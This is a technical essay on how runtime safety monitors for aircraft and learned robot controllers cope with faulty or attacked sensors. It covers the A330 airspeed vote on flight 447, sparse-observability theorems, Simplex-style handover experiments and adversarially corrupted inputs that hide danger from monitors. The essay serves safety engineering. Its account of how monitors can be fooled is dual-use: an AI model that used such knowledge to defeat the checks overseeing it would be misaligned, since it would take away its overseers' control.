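In the BEA's icing figures for an A330 at 35,000 ft, a healthy probe gives an airspeed of 272 kt and an iced one gives 97 kt. If two probes ice up together, the readings are 272, 97 and 97, and the median is 97. The healthy reading differs from the other two by 175 kt, so the A330's voting rule rejects it and averages the two iced readings. On Lufthansa flight 1829, a vote rejected the one working angle-of-attack vane in much the same way.

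The A330's other check reacts when the voted speed falls by more than 30 kt in one second, so it catches sudden icing. Suppose instead that ice lowers two probes' readings by 10 kt every second.

| Time | Healthy probe | Each icing probe | Speed the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 272 kt | 272 kt | 272 kt |
| 3 s | 272 kt | 242 kt | 242 kt |
| 10 s | 272 kt | 172 kt | 172 kt |
| 17.5 s | 272 kt | 97 kt | 97 kt |

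The voted speed never falls faster than 10 kt per second, so the 30 kt rule does not trip, and at some point during the fall the computers discard the healthy probe. If all three probes ice at that rate, their readings never disagree, and after ten seconds the computers would be using a speed 100 kt too low with neither check triggered. Real icing may rarely be so smooth, and on flight 447 the voted speed dropped sharply enough for the computers to detect it, but the designers could not rely on icing to cause such a sharp drop.

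### How many wrong sensors a system can survive

No voting rule can reliably find the true airspeed from those three readings alone. An aircraft flying at 272 kt with two probes reading too low could produce readings of 272, 97 and 97, but so could an aircraft flying at 97 kt with one probe reading too high. Any rule that correctly picks 272 in the first case will also pick it in the second, where it is wrong.

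Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, generalised this to sensors that measure different things. Their theorem applies to linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the present one:

x(t+1) = A·x(t),  y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state, for instance a position and a speed, and A describes how it evolves. The vector y contains the sensor readings, C describes how each sensor responds to the state, and e is the sensor error, which is zero for a healthy sensor and can take any value for a faulty one. The theorem assumes only that at most q sensors are faulty and that the set of faulty sensors stays the same throughout the period. The equations omit the control commands because the monitor knows them and can subtract their effect.

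A system is observable if a sequence of sensor readings determines its state. Shoukry and Tabuada, in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013), define a system as s-sparse observable if it remains observable after losing any s sensors. An estimator can recover the state despite q arbitrarily wrong sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

The factor of two comes from the ambiguity in the airspeed example. If two of four probes may be faulty, readings of 272, 272, 97 and 97 don't determine the airspeed, because either pair could be the faulty one. A fifth probe resolves the ambiguity. For identical sensors, the condition therefore reduces to majority voting, which needs 2q + 1 sensors to tolerate q faults, or three probes to tolerate one.

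Detecting an error takes less redundancy than correcting it. The same is true of error-correcting codes, and *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) interprets sparse observability in terms of such codes. According to *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), a system can detect errors in up to s sensors if and only if it is s-sparse observable, whereas correcting them requires 2s-sparse observability. So a monitor with three probes can detect that one or two of them are wrong, but can identify the faulty probe only if there is just one.

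The A330's vote treats a disagreement as a single fault and corrects it. If two probes have iced together, the vote discards a valid warning. A rule that abandoned normal law at every disagreement would avoid this error when the readings are 272, 97 and 97, but the crew would lose their protections whenever one probe was blocked. That tradeoff seems poor if single failures are common, and better if ice usually blocks probes in pairs.

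Fawzi and colleagues showed that if some control law can stabilise a linear system using readings from sensors, q of which may be faulty, then an estimator can also recover the system's state from those readings. Skipping state estimation therefore does not let a controller stabilise a linear system whose state can't be recovered.

### What a monitor needs to know

A monitor has an easier task than an estimator, since it only has to determine which side of a safety limit the machine is on. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) uses this difference to extend the theorem to runtime assurance. Its setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells and a monitor can hand over to a verified fallback, but the mathematics covers linear systems in general. A monitor that intervenes only when the machine is actually close to its limit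 can guarantee safety with q faulty sensors if and only if, whichever 2q sensors one removes, the remaining sensors still determine how close the machine is to that limit.

Suppose, for example, that a robot on a straight track has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and any one of the three may be wrong. Without the two position sensors, the speed sensor can't determine where the robot is, so the system fails the test for recovering the full state. But successive positions also give the speed, so each of the three sensors can determine it alone. With one arbitrary fault, a monitor can therefore still enforce a speed limit, but it can't ensure that the robot stops before the end of the track.

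In Al-Eryani's model network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one bad measurement if it needed the full state, two if the limit concerned a single cell, and three if the limit concerned the total load. The gain over needing the full state depends on the limit and the system. There was no gain for a limit on three alternate cells, or for any limit in networks arranged as a chain.

On Flight 447, the computers could not establish the airspeed, but a wing stalls because of its angle of attack, and the vanes that measure this were working. The A330's critical angle falls as Mach number rises, so the monitor would still have needed a rough idea of speed, though not the precise value that the vote was meant to supply.

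The general theorem allows faults in any sensor, but designers often know which sensors a particular hazard can affect. Al-Eryani shows that if the sensors outside this vulnerable group determine the state on their own, the monitor still decides correctly even when every sensor inside the group fails. In the six-cell network, outsiders could influence the six handset measurements but not the counters inside the base stations. Increasing the number of counters from two to three raised the number of bad handset measurements the monitor could survive from one to all six.

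On an aircraft, sensors should be grouped by what can corrupt them, not by instrument type. Ice can reach the pitot probes and, as on flight 1829, the angle-of-attack vanes, so the vanes belong in the vulnerable group only in some weather. Inertial units and satellite navigation stay outside that group whatever the weather.

These results assume readings without noise, a handover without delay and an exact model of the system. The last assumption matters most when the model is learned from data. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples of the network's output, with an error of about 0.14% in its dynamics. By the exact mathematical test, the fitted model could survive three bad measurements, but the true figure was one. The fitted model contained faint traces of the hidden states in sensors that actually carried none, and ordinary noise would drown out those traces. A count of survivable faults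 is therefore not much use without a minimum signal strength.

### Weather has no intent

This theory grew out of computer security and considers the worst errors an attacker could choose. The favourable half of the result also covers errors caused by snow and ice, because a system that meets the condition is safe against any errors in up to q sensors, whatever their cause. Tan and colleagues state that their model covers ordinary faults and failures as well as deliberate interference.

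The impossibility half matters less because it proves that some combination of errors would deceive every monitor, and weather may never produce that combination. Unrelated random errors in several sensors seldom agree with one another, or with the way the machine moves, for long. If a designer knows how often such errors occur, a probability calculation works better. Al-Eryani describes an earlier analysis of this kind that uses the monitor's delays and its measured rates of missed detections and false alarms to bound the risk.

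Weather produces related errors in identical sensors. Ice crystals push the reading of every blocked pitot probe towards the static pressure, and two vanes that freeze during the same climb stick at nearly the same angle. The faulty sensors then agree with each other, as the impossibility proof requires, without anyone intending it. Error rates measured in familiar conditions are also a poor guide to error rates in unfamiliar ones, where a learned controller is most likely to need its monitor.

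In one respect, weather can be worse than the attacker in the theory, who can corrupt at most q sensors. On flight 447, ice affected all three probes. The set of faulty sensors also changed, contrary to the theorem's assumption, because the standby probe failed, recovered for about four seconds and failed again.

The proof also requires that the machine can reach the dangerous state that the readings conceal. Al-Eryani states this as a separate assumption, and it failed in 5 of 14 model networks because their controllers had too few actuators to push the system into that state. A controller can meet the assumption just by following false sensor readings. Suppose the airspeed reading drifts down by 1 kt per second while automatic thrust holds the indicated speed at 272 kt. The engines add power and the real speed rises, but the indicated speed hardly changes, so a monitor that watches only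 the indicated speed cannot detect the rise. Most of the 747 pilots in the simulator made a similar error, following a false airspeed until the stall warning went off.

### An airspeed from the wing

A monitor that is to survive the loss of all three pitot probes needs an airspeed from something else, and the lift equation offers one. In level flight the lift equals the weight, which the BEA writes as m·g = K·Ps·Cl·M². In a turn or in turbulence the wing carries n times the weight, where n is the load factor, which accelerometers measure. Solving for the Mach number gives

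M = √( n·m·g / (K·Ps·Cl(α)) ).

The weight is the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, and was 205.5 tonnes on flight 447 when the probes iced. The static pressure Ps comes from the static sensors and the angle of attack α from the vanes, so the calculation doesn't use a pitot probe. The small correction that Ps needs and the lift coefficient Cl both depend on Mach number, so a computer would start from a guess and repeat the calculation until the answer settled.

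The weak point is the angle of attack. According to the BEA, in calm air one extra degree corresponds to a speed about 25 kt lower in cruise, but only about 5 kt lower at take-off or on approach. The lift equation explains the difference. If lift grows in a straight line from α₀, the angle at which the wing produces none, then speed varies as 1/√(α − α₀), and

dV/dα = −V / (2(α − α₀)).

At 272 kt, a slope of 25 kt per degree means that the wing is working about 5.4 degrees above its zero-lift angle. On approach at an assumed 140 kt, a slope of 5 kt per degree means 14 degrees. A vane error of one degree is a large share of the working angle in cruise, so it causes a large error in the speed estimate. Weight matters much less, since an error of two tonnes, or about 1%, would shift the cruise estimate by less than 2 kt.

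An airspeed estimate that may be 25 kt out is accurate enough to detect an iced probe that is 175 kt out. It is a poor replacement for the airspeed indicator, because an A330 in cruise has only about 40 kt between its normal speed and the stall warning. The weather that ices the probes can also freeze the angle-of-attack vanes used for the estimate. If the vanes froze at their cruise angle, the estimate would stay near cruise speed however much the aircraft slowed, and a monitor could not tell from the disagreement whether the estimate or the probes were wrong.

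For small drones, *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) proposes calculating airspeed from the propeller's power and rotation rate, with no model of how the aircraft flies. Ice in a pitot tube would not affect those two measurements, but ice on the propeller presumably would.

### The wind that could not exist

A third estimate uses the wind. In the BEA's icing example, the aircraft has a true airspeed of 461 kt and a 30 kt headwind, so it moves over the ground at 431 kt. The inertial units measure ground speed without any air data. When the iced probe reduces the calculated true airspeed to 182 kt, the computers can account for the ground speed only with a tailwind of

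431 − 182 = 249 kt.

The implied wind has changed by 279 kt in the time it takes ice to block a tube, which no real wind does. The *enhanced autopilot system* from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in New York State builds on the same relation. Its software compares airspeed with satellite-derived ground speed and forecast winds, and looks for the pattern that a known fault produces in the three.

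Unlike the A330's two speed checks, this check also catches errors that build up slowly. In the BEA's example, the indicated airspeed fell by 175 kt and the implied wind changed by 279 kt, or about 1.6 kt of wind for each knot of airspeed. At that ratio, if the monitor raises an alarm when the implied wind is more than 50 kt from the forecast, and the forecast is right, an airspeed error can reach only about 31 kt before the alarm, whether it builds up in a second or in ten minutes. Three probes drifting down together at 10 kt per second would trigger the alarm after about three seconds.

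Forecasts are not exact, however. If the true wind already differed from the forecast by 50 kt in the opposite direction, the hidden airspeed error could reach about 62 kt, which is more than the margin to the stall warning. The check limits the error but does not eliminate it, and a tighter threshold would cause more false alarms.

*Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (Wan and Keviczky, 2016) describes a fault detector for the European research project RECONFIGURE, which provided a simulated airliner for such tests. The detector is meant for cases where several sensors fail at once, because voting among three sensors can handle only one fault. It predicts the angle of attack and the airspeed, mainly from inertial data, and treats the wind as unknown but limited. A sensor counts as faulty if it strays too far from the prediction too often within a short period. Wan and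 Keviczky report that the method was effective in simulated flights where two of the three sensors jammed, drifted or oscillated together. Airbus engineers gave preliminary confirmation that it could run in real time, though it still needed to use less computation.

Without known limits on the wind's speed and acceleration, a detector could attribute any change in airspeed to the wind. A companion paper, *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016), notes that engineers could instead widen the alarm threshold to allow for gusts, but would then miss smaller faults. The limits let them keep the threshold tight.

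### Detectors that read the same inputs as the network

A common proposal for learned controllers is a novelty detector, which compares the network's inputs with its training data and raises an alarm when they look unfamiliar. It can be very good at noticing strange inputs. For example, neither readings of 272, 97 and 97 at 35,000 ft nor a rangefinder image full of snow is likely to appear in the training data.

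A monitor cannot detect a corrupted input that looks the same as a healthy one. The two vanes that froze before the Perpignan accident read 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal angles in cruise. A detector that received only those readings, at a normal cruising speed, would have had the same input as on a healthy flight and would have had to give the same answer. More training data or a larger network would not help, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two situations. A detector that also received the reading from the unfrozen third vane, or an estimate of the aircraft's weight, could check the frozen readings against it.

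Al-Eryani proves a closely related result for monitors that judge learned agents by how well their reports match what other agents expect. If every input to such a monitor can be corrupted, it is not guaranteed to survive even one fault. In a simulation with five agents, a monitor of this kind lowered its trust score for an agent that was simply mistaken from 1.00 to 0.02. When all five honestly reported measurements that were false but consistent, the monitor still worked as designed, but because it measured consistency, no agent's score fell below 0.48 and the network left its safe region.

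### Acting on every state that fits the data

A monitor that cannot tell which of several states is the true one can keep a list of them all and make sure that its decision is safe for each. In the method Tan and colleagues describe, the computer takes every combination of sensors that might be healthy, checks whether their recent readings fit a single state, and adds that state to the list if they do. The list is finite if the system is s-sparse observable, where s is the largest number of sensors that may be faulty.

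The controller then looks for a command that is safe for every state on the list, using a control barrier function. This is a measure h of the distance to the safety limit, positive inside it and zero at the edge. A command is acceptable if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(present state),

with γ between 0 and 1, so that each step uses up at most a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. From the commands that pass this test for every listed state, the computer picks the one closest to what the main controller wanted. In a simulation, a vehicle moving on a plane had eight sensors, three of them false, and four different states fitted the readings. The controller never learned which was true, but it kept the vehicle inside its permitted square.

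Al-Eryani applied the same idea to the decision to hand over, and compared several monitors on one simulated case in which the readings were consistent with both a safe state and an unsafe one. The safety limit was 1, and the peak is the furthest the true state went.

| What the monitor did when the data were ambiguous | Peak | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted one state that fitted, in this case the harmless one | 52.9 | never |
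| Handed over as soon as the data were ambiguous | 0.228 | step 5 |
| Handed over when the worst state that fitted came near the limit | 0.580 | step 13 |
| Did the same, but with an estimate several steps old | 18.5 | step 18 |

The third monitor kept the system safe and let the learned controller run eight steps longer than the second. The fourth used the same rule but failed because it listed the states as of the start of its observation window without projecting them forward to the present.

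Considering every possible state makes safety almost free in theory. As long as the true state is on the list, the worst state on the list is at least as bad as the truth, so the monitor cannot be late. The price is unnecessary handovers. Suppose the learned controller should be free to run while the true safety measure is below τ₀, the monitor hands over at a higher level τ, and sensor noise has a total size of at most v̄ over the observation window. Al-Eryani shows that the monitor avoids needless handovers if and only if

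visibility ≥ 2v̄ / (τ − τ₀),

where visibility is the strength with which the least visible change in the safety measure still shows up after the loss of any 2q sensors. In a model network with a visibility of 0.913 and a gap of 0.1 between the two levels, the condition held at a noise level of 0.03 and failed at 0.1. If visibility is zero, the list can always include an unsafe state and the machine may spend all its time in fallback mode. Corrupted sensors can then stop the learned controller from doing its job, though they cannot make it dangerous.

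Real sensors are noisy, so the list cannot consist of exact points. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) expand each point into a small region and look for commands that are safe throughout all of the regions. They tested this on a four-rotor drone that had to stay inside a square. The drone had two copies of its position and speed readings, and they tested four kinds of error in one copy. The drone left the square in three of the four cases with an ordinary safety filter, which treated the readings as correct. The new filter brought it back each time. However, both copies came from the same estimator, so the uncorrupted copy was as accurate as the drone's own state estimate, and the test did not include two sensors with separate noise.

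The computation grows quickly with the number of sensors. Eight sensors with three possible faults give 56 combinations to check, and thirty sensors with ten possible faults give about 30 million. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), from the same group as the drone experiment, presents a method that needs less computation.

A harder problem arises when no single command is safe for every state on the list. The guarantee for the drone assumes that such a command always exists, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to verify. When the filter found none, it ordered the drone to stop, which is safe at any of its possible positions. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and if its speed might be either 272 or 97 kt, lowering the nose could save it from a stall at 97 kt but take it towards overspeed at 272 kt.

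An airliner's closest equivalent to the drone's stop command is the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Pilots set a specified pitch and thrust that lead to a safe speed from any state near normal cruise, so they don't need to know which of those states they are in. The same settings might not recover an aircraft that has already stalled, and the range of speeds consistent with the data widens the longer the pilots go without a good reading. They therefore have to start the procedure while every state consistent with the data is still close to cruise, which on flight 447 meant within about the first half-minute.

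## Tests of learned controllers with a monitor and a fallback

A runtime monitor can tolerate some false readings if its other sensors still detect the danger. Few experiments with learned controllers test this. Most disturb the machine or the network but leave the monitor's sensors alone, so they test whether a fallback can save the machine from a bad network when the measurements are good.

The theory behind these experiments has the same limitation. According to Al-Eryani, Seto and Sha originated the Simplex architecture, Phan and colleagues extended it to neural controllers, and Mehmood and colleagues removed the need to verify the fallback in advance by deciding during operation when to switch. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phan's 2020 version also passed limited information from the safe controller to the network, which reduced unnecessary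 handovers. The published guarantees that Al-Eryani reviews hold if the monitor receives the true state or makes random errors at a known rate. Neither condition is met when ice blocks three pitot probes at the same time.

### A pendulum, a rover and a simulated car

Nesti and colleagues demonstrated their Simplex design on two machines. One was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely on the end of a motor-driven arm, which the controller must keep balanced upright. A neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, set the motor voltage. The network and the monitor used the same four numbers, the angles of the arm and the rod and their rates of change, all derived from two encoders. With x standing for these four numbers, the monitor computed

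xᵀ·P·x,

where the matrix P describes an ellipsoid that fits inside the region from which a simple linear controller can restore balance. The result is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor handed over to the linear controller at 1 and gave control back to the network only below 0.1, so that the two controllers did not alternate rapidly.

The experimenters then pushed the pendulum. In the published run, it was losing its balance under the network's control when the monitor switched to the linear controller, which recovered it, and the network then resumed control. The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time, which was a concern because the slowest cycle took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available.

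The monitor should test the predicted next state, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to a state from which it could not recover. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because the problem never arose in their experiments and the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) includes such a prediction for a mobile robot whose main controller was a network trained to imitate demonstrations. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the design. In a more detailed simulator, which included effects missing from those equations, the engineers had to find by experiment how far ahead the monitor must look. Tests on the real robot gave a similar figure.

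Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover, which drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. A lidar, or laser rangefinder, measured three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. The network used these distances to steer, and the monitor used them to determine which of three safety zones the rover was in. The monitor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one. In the inner zone, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue.

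The experimenters sent the rover towards a wall at about 3 m/s, and the zones left it enough room to stop. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within the lidar's 100 ms cycle. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the rover completed the course, with the monitor capping its speed near the walls.

On both machines, a hypervisor kept the network's software apart from the monitor's. However, the rover's network received its distances from the monitor's side of the computer, so an error in the lidar or its processing would have given both wrong distances. Nesti and colleagues sensibly chose lidar for the monitor because poor lighting and distortion affect cameras more, but they did not test the system with corrupted lidar or encoder data.

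Bansal and colleagues tested TransFuser++, a network that drives using a camera and a lidar, in the CARLA driving simulator. A separate safety layer processed the lidar data with a geometric method whose detection limits engineers can calculate. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least k·x + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. These limits determine the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time.

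An earlier design, Perception Simplex, braked to a full stop whenever the network missed an obstacle that the safety layer considered critical. It had no information about lanes, so it also stopped for some obstacles beside the road ahead. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer gets the lane boundaries from the network and only releases the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane. To simulate the network missing an obstacle, the experimenters recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, ten times for each condition.

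| System | Obstacle in the car's own lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | collided in every run | finished 10 of 10 runs, in 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | stopped in every run | finished 1 of 10 runs, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | stopped in every run | finished 7 of 10 runs, in about 15.1 s |

In a second simulator, the safety layer could also send the obstacle's location to the planner. The car then steered around the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 runs.

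Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works and that the lane estimate is correct. They justify using the lane estimate by treating lane detection and obstacle detection as independent, since neither uses the other's output. Their own formula shows what the link costs if both are wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes a failure, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error corrupts the safety layer. Perception Simplex then fails with probability f₁, and Synergistic Simplex with probability

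f₁ + f₂·f₃·(1 − f₁).

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the risk rises from 20% to 56%. Bansal and colleagues place this case outside their guarantee. But although the two detectors' software is independent, both use the same camera and lidar, so snow or a dirty lens could well cause the two errors together.

A monitor can also miss a danger that its safety rule leaves out. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, injected faulty commands into a simulated car, such as skipping a required checkpoint. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted checkpoints, forbidden areas and remaining fuel, the car completed 73%. A rule-based planner issued the commands in that comparison.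 In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, a pretrained network issued them, and it could not overcome the faults by itself either. The sensors stayed healthy throughout.

### Aircraft under safety limits

The X-62 VISTA is a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and engineers use it to test autonomous flight software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly near another aircraft. Runtime assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The plan restricted flights to daylight and required the team to rehearse every scenario in simulation.

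A later paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), tested such a network in simulation. The network had learned to command thrust, roll rate and load factor through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by rewarding good results. A safety filter changed its commands when they would have caused a collision or taken the aircraft out of the permitted area. The model of the aircraft came from flight-test data, and the simulator also tracked angle of attack and other limits. The test combined a learned controller with a safety limit, as discussed in the earlier analysis, but the simulator determined how accurate the aircraft's measurements were.

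*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a safety filter on the VISTA jet between 9 and 20 September 2024. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. It blended the pilot's commands smoothly with those of a backup controller, so there was no abrupt handover. The main controller was a human, although the VISTA can also fly under an AI pilot. The result is good evidence that such a filter can restrain an aggressive pilot on a fast jet, much as Airbus's envelope protection does. The test points combined different safety limits, but they don't show how the filter would behave with frozen vanes or iced probes.

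Camera-guided taxiing poses the sensor problem more directly. TaxiNet is a network that looks at the runway through a camera on the right wing of a small aircraft and estimates the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ.

A one-metre error in the network's position estimate changes the steering by 0.74 degrees, just as a real one-metre displacement would. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, and *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes 30-second simulator tests of this requirement, some starting up to 8 m to one side. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to the camera's pixels. With this noise, a simulated aircraft that started 5 m from the centreline and taxied 100 m at 5 m/s could not reach a 90% likelihood of coming within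 1 m of the line.

Both tests examined the network and its steering rule, not a monitor. A monitor would need a second source, perhaps satellite navigation, to catch a false but plausible estimate of p.

### Robots that learn how much to use their cameras

Engineers who build walking robots have had to deal with bad sensor data more often, because cameras and lidars regularly misread grass, glass, shadows and water. A robot can walk blind, using its joint angles and inertial sensors, but it detects a step only by touching it, so it has to move cautiously and can't prepare for a gap. *Heuristic Planning for Rough Terrain Locomotion in Presence of External Disturbances* (2018) proposed hand-designed layers of control for different qualities of vision, with blind walking as the lowest layer, similar to the series of control laws on an Airbus.

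Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a network that learned how to combine a terrain map with joint and inertial sensing. To mislead it, they had a four-legged robot step on a foam block that looked solid but could not support a foot. The controller at first followed the map. Once the foot sank in, it quickly revised its estimate of the ground height, and it kept the revised estimate after the foot left the ground. On a raised, slippery surface, it relied on joint and inertial sensing until the map became usable again.

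The difference between this and an explicit switch shows up in one formula. Let p stand for the joint and inertial data, e for the terrain features from the camera or lidar, and π for the walking network. Then

action = π(p, w·e).

In an explicit switch, a separate component sets w to 0 or 1 by a stated rule. In learned weighting, w can take any value between them, it may differ for each feature, and the network computes it as part of everything else. If a map shows a 20 cm block and w drops from 0.9 to 0.1 after a bad step, the map's contribution to the estimated height falls from 18 cm to 2 cm without any change of mode. (These numbers are invented.)

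*CAP* (2026), on humanoid robots, argues for this kind of continuous blending because a switch discards a partly corrupted depth image, whereas a network can clean it up and use what remains. That is a fair point, but with learned weighting, nothing tells a supervisor when the robot is walking blind. The crew of flight 447 at least had the "PROT LOST" message. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a learned component report explicitly when its status is unknown or degraded, though they propose this as a research agenda and did not test it.

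Several later studies corrupted the robot's view of the terrain:

- *JEPLO* (2026) ran 500 simulated trials per method for each pattern of blocked lidar. A version trained without such blockages deteriorated sharply under every pattern, on stairs and on boxes. One rival method did worse on boxes with a clear view than with a blocked one, perhaps because its training had made the clear view the unfamiliar case.
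- *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) removed depth points or replaced them with random ones. Performance did not fall, and sometimes rose slightly, which the paper attributes to more cautious walking when more of the map is uncertain. With one front camera switched off, the robot still managed most terrain but struggled to climb high obstacles.
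- *KiVi* (2025) covered the camera of a real robot entirely. It kept walking with conservative, stable movements. A version without a separate pathway for joint sensing behaved unstably and sometimes pitched abruptly.

In these networks one component is both monitor and controller, so the two functions share sensors. The designers corrupted the cameras and lidars but not the joint and inertial sensors, on which the whole system then depended.

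### A switch between seeing and blind walking

Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VB-Com*, gave each of two humanoid robots a pair of controllers, one that used a height map of the ground built from lidar and one that walked blind. The component that chose between them used only recent joint and inertial sensor data, not the lidar or the map, to predict the training reward each controller would earn from that moment. The blind controller took over when its predicted reward was higher, or when the predictions dropped well below their recent average. The component did not switch controllers while the joints were moving fast.

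The experimenters added increasing noise to the height map on simulated gaps, hurdles and obstacles at the hardest training level.

| Noise in the map | Goals reached, vision only | Goals reached, with switch | Time in collision, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 84% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 73% | 82% | 2.1% |
| 70% | 55% | 82% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 49% | 85% | 2.6% |

Blind walking alone reached 84% of goals and spent 2.6% of the time in collision. The switch therefore reached no more goals than never using the lidar. It reduced collisions when the map was good and performed no worse when the map was useless. The fallback was far from safe by aviation standards, since the blind controller failed in about a third of the runs.

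Without the rule's threshold on falling predictions, the share of goals reached dropped to 48%. When Ren and colleagues trained the predictors on a horizon of one step instead of 50, it was 60%, because the two controllers interrupted each other's movements. On the real robots, they fed the vision controller a map of zeros. The robots hit two hurdles in a row and recovered both times, and they also recovered after stepping into a gap that the map did not show.

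This monitor uses no input that a bad map can corrupt, in line with the theory of confined faults. However, the switch comes late, because the prediction falls only after a false map has caused the robot to hit or miss something. A humanoid that stumbles can often recover, but an aircraft whose monitor waited for the stall would be in a much worse position.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tried to detect the corruption beforehand, on a four-legged robot with a single depth camera. Their network predicts terrain features from the camera and how wrong those features are likely to be. A small gate network uses both outputs, along with joint and inertial data, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8. While it is closed, the walking network receives zeros in place of terrain features, which it can handle because its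 training included long spells of the same input.

In simulation, the experimenters injected blank images, large false rectangles and random noise, in stronger forms than in training. They ran 100 episodes on each of five types of terrain.

| Ground | Never trained to walk blind | Trained to walk blind, no gate | Trained to walk blind, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough flat | 0% | 96% | 100% |
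| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from training in the degraded mode. The explicit gate added another 4 to 22 percentage points, probably because small leftover errors in the terrain features still disturbed the network without a gate.

An explicit gate also lets researchers count its mistakes. With the kinds of corruption used in training, the gate missed 3.1% of time steps. With two kinds not used in training, random stripes and elliptical patches like reflections, it missed 24%. It closed wrongly on only about 0.3% to 0.4% of steps. A missed step does not always mean a missed event, since a burst of corruption can last several seconds and a closed gate is slow to reopen. Even so, the miss rate rose almost eightfold with unfamiliar corruptions, which tests on familiar ones would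 not have shown.

Wang and colleagues then tested the real robot on flat ground and stairs with six corruptions, including a flashlight, a waving mirror and a covered camera. It failed in 7 of 180 trials. Five of the failures came from one corruption, a software blur that mixed each depth image with earlier ones, on stairs at 0.5 and 1 m/s. A rough calculation suggests why. If each image kept a weight of 0.8 on the older images, the picture was on average

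0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 frames old,

or 0.4 seconds at the camera's 10 frames per second. At 1 m/s the robot travels 40 cm in that time, and the stair treads were 30 cm deep. The image would have looked like a staircase, only in the wrong place. The Perpignan vanes erred in a similar way, with values that were false but normal. The published results do not say whether the gate stayed open in those trials, so this explanation is only a likely one.

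### Corrupting what the monitor reads

A study of drone traffic comes closest to the situation on flight 447, because satellite navigation errors corrupt the data used by both the learned controller and the safety mechanism. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, simulated about 65 delivery drones per run on crossing routes. A network on each drone could make it slow down, hold speed or accelerate, and two drones within 100 m of each other counted as a near collision. The network was trained on accurate data and almost never allowed a near collision.

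The simulated interference shifted positions by up to 60 m along each axis and speeds by up to 2 m/s, always in the direction that hid the danger. Two drones that appeared to be 200 m apart along one axis could therefore be as close as

200 − 2 × 60 = 80 m.

Zongo and Wei tested two defences, both of which began by working out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reports. The first checked the network's chosen action with a control barrier function and replaced the action if it failed. This made almost no difference. The second gave the network the positions from that worst case and let it choose freely, which cut near collisions by 90%.

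Zongo and Wei credit the network's learned habits, such as reacting early and adjusting speed smoothly, which the hand-written check overrode with cruder choices. This casts doubt on the Simplex assumption that the simple component is the safer one. But the network was untrustworthy only because of its inputs, so the result is little evidence about a network that is itself at fault. The successful defence applied the same pessimism all the time, up to a limit that the designers had to choose in advance. Unlike a usual monitor, it never detected interference or handed over control. It also assumed that each drone's heading, which comes from a magnetometer and inertial sensors, was always right.

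The tests with an explicit monitor or filter compare as follows.

| Study | What the monitor read | Did the controller read it too? | Did the experimenters corrupt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues, pendulum | angle encoders | yes | no |
| Nesti and colleagues, rover | lidar | yes | no |
| Bansal and colleagues | lidar, and lanes from the network | yes | no |
| Ren and colleagues | joint and inertial sensors | yes, along with the height map | no, only the height map |
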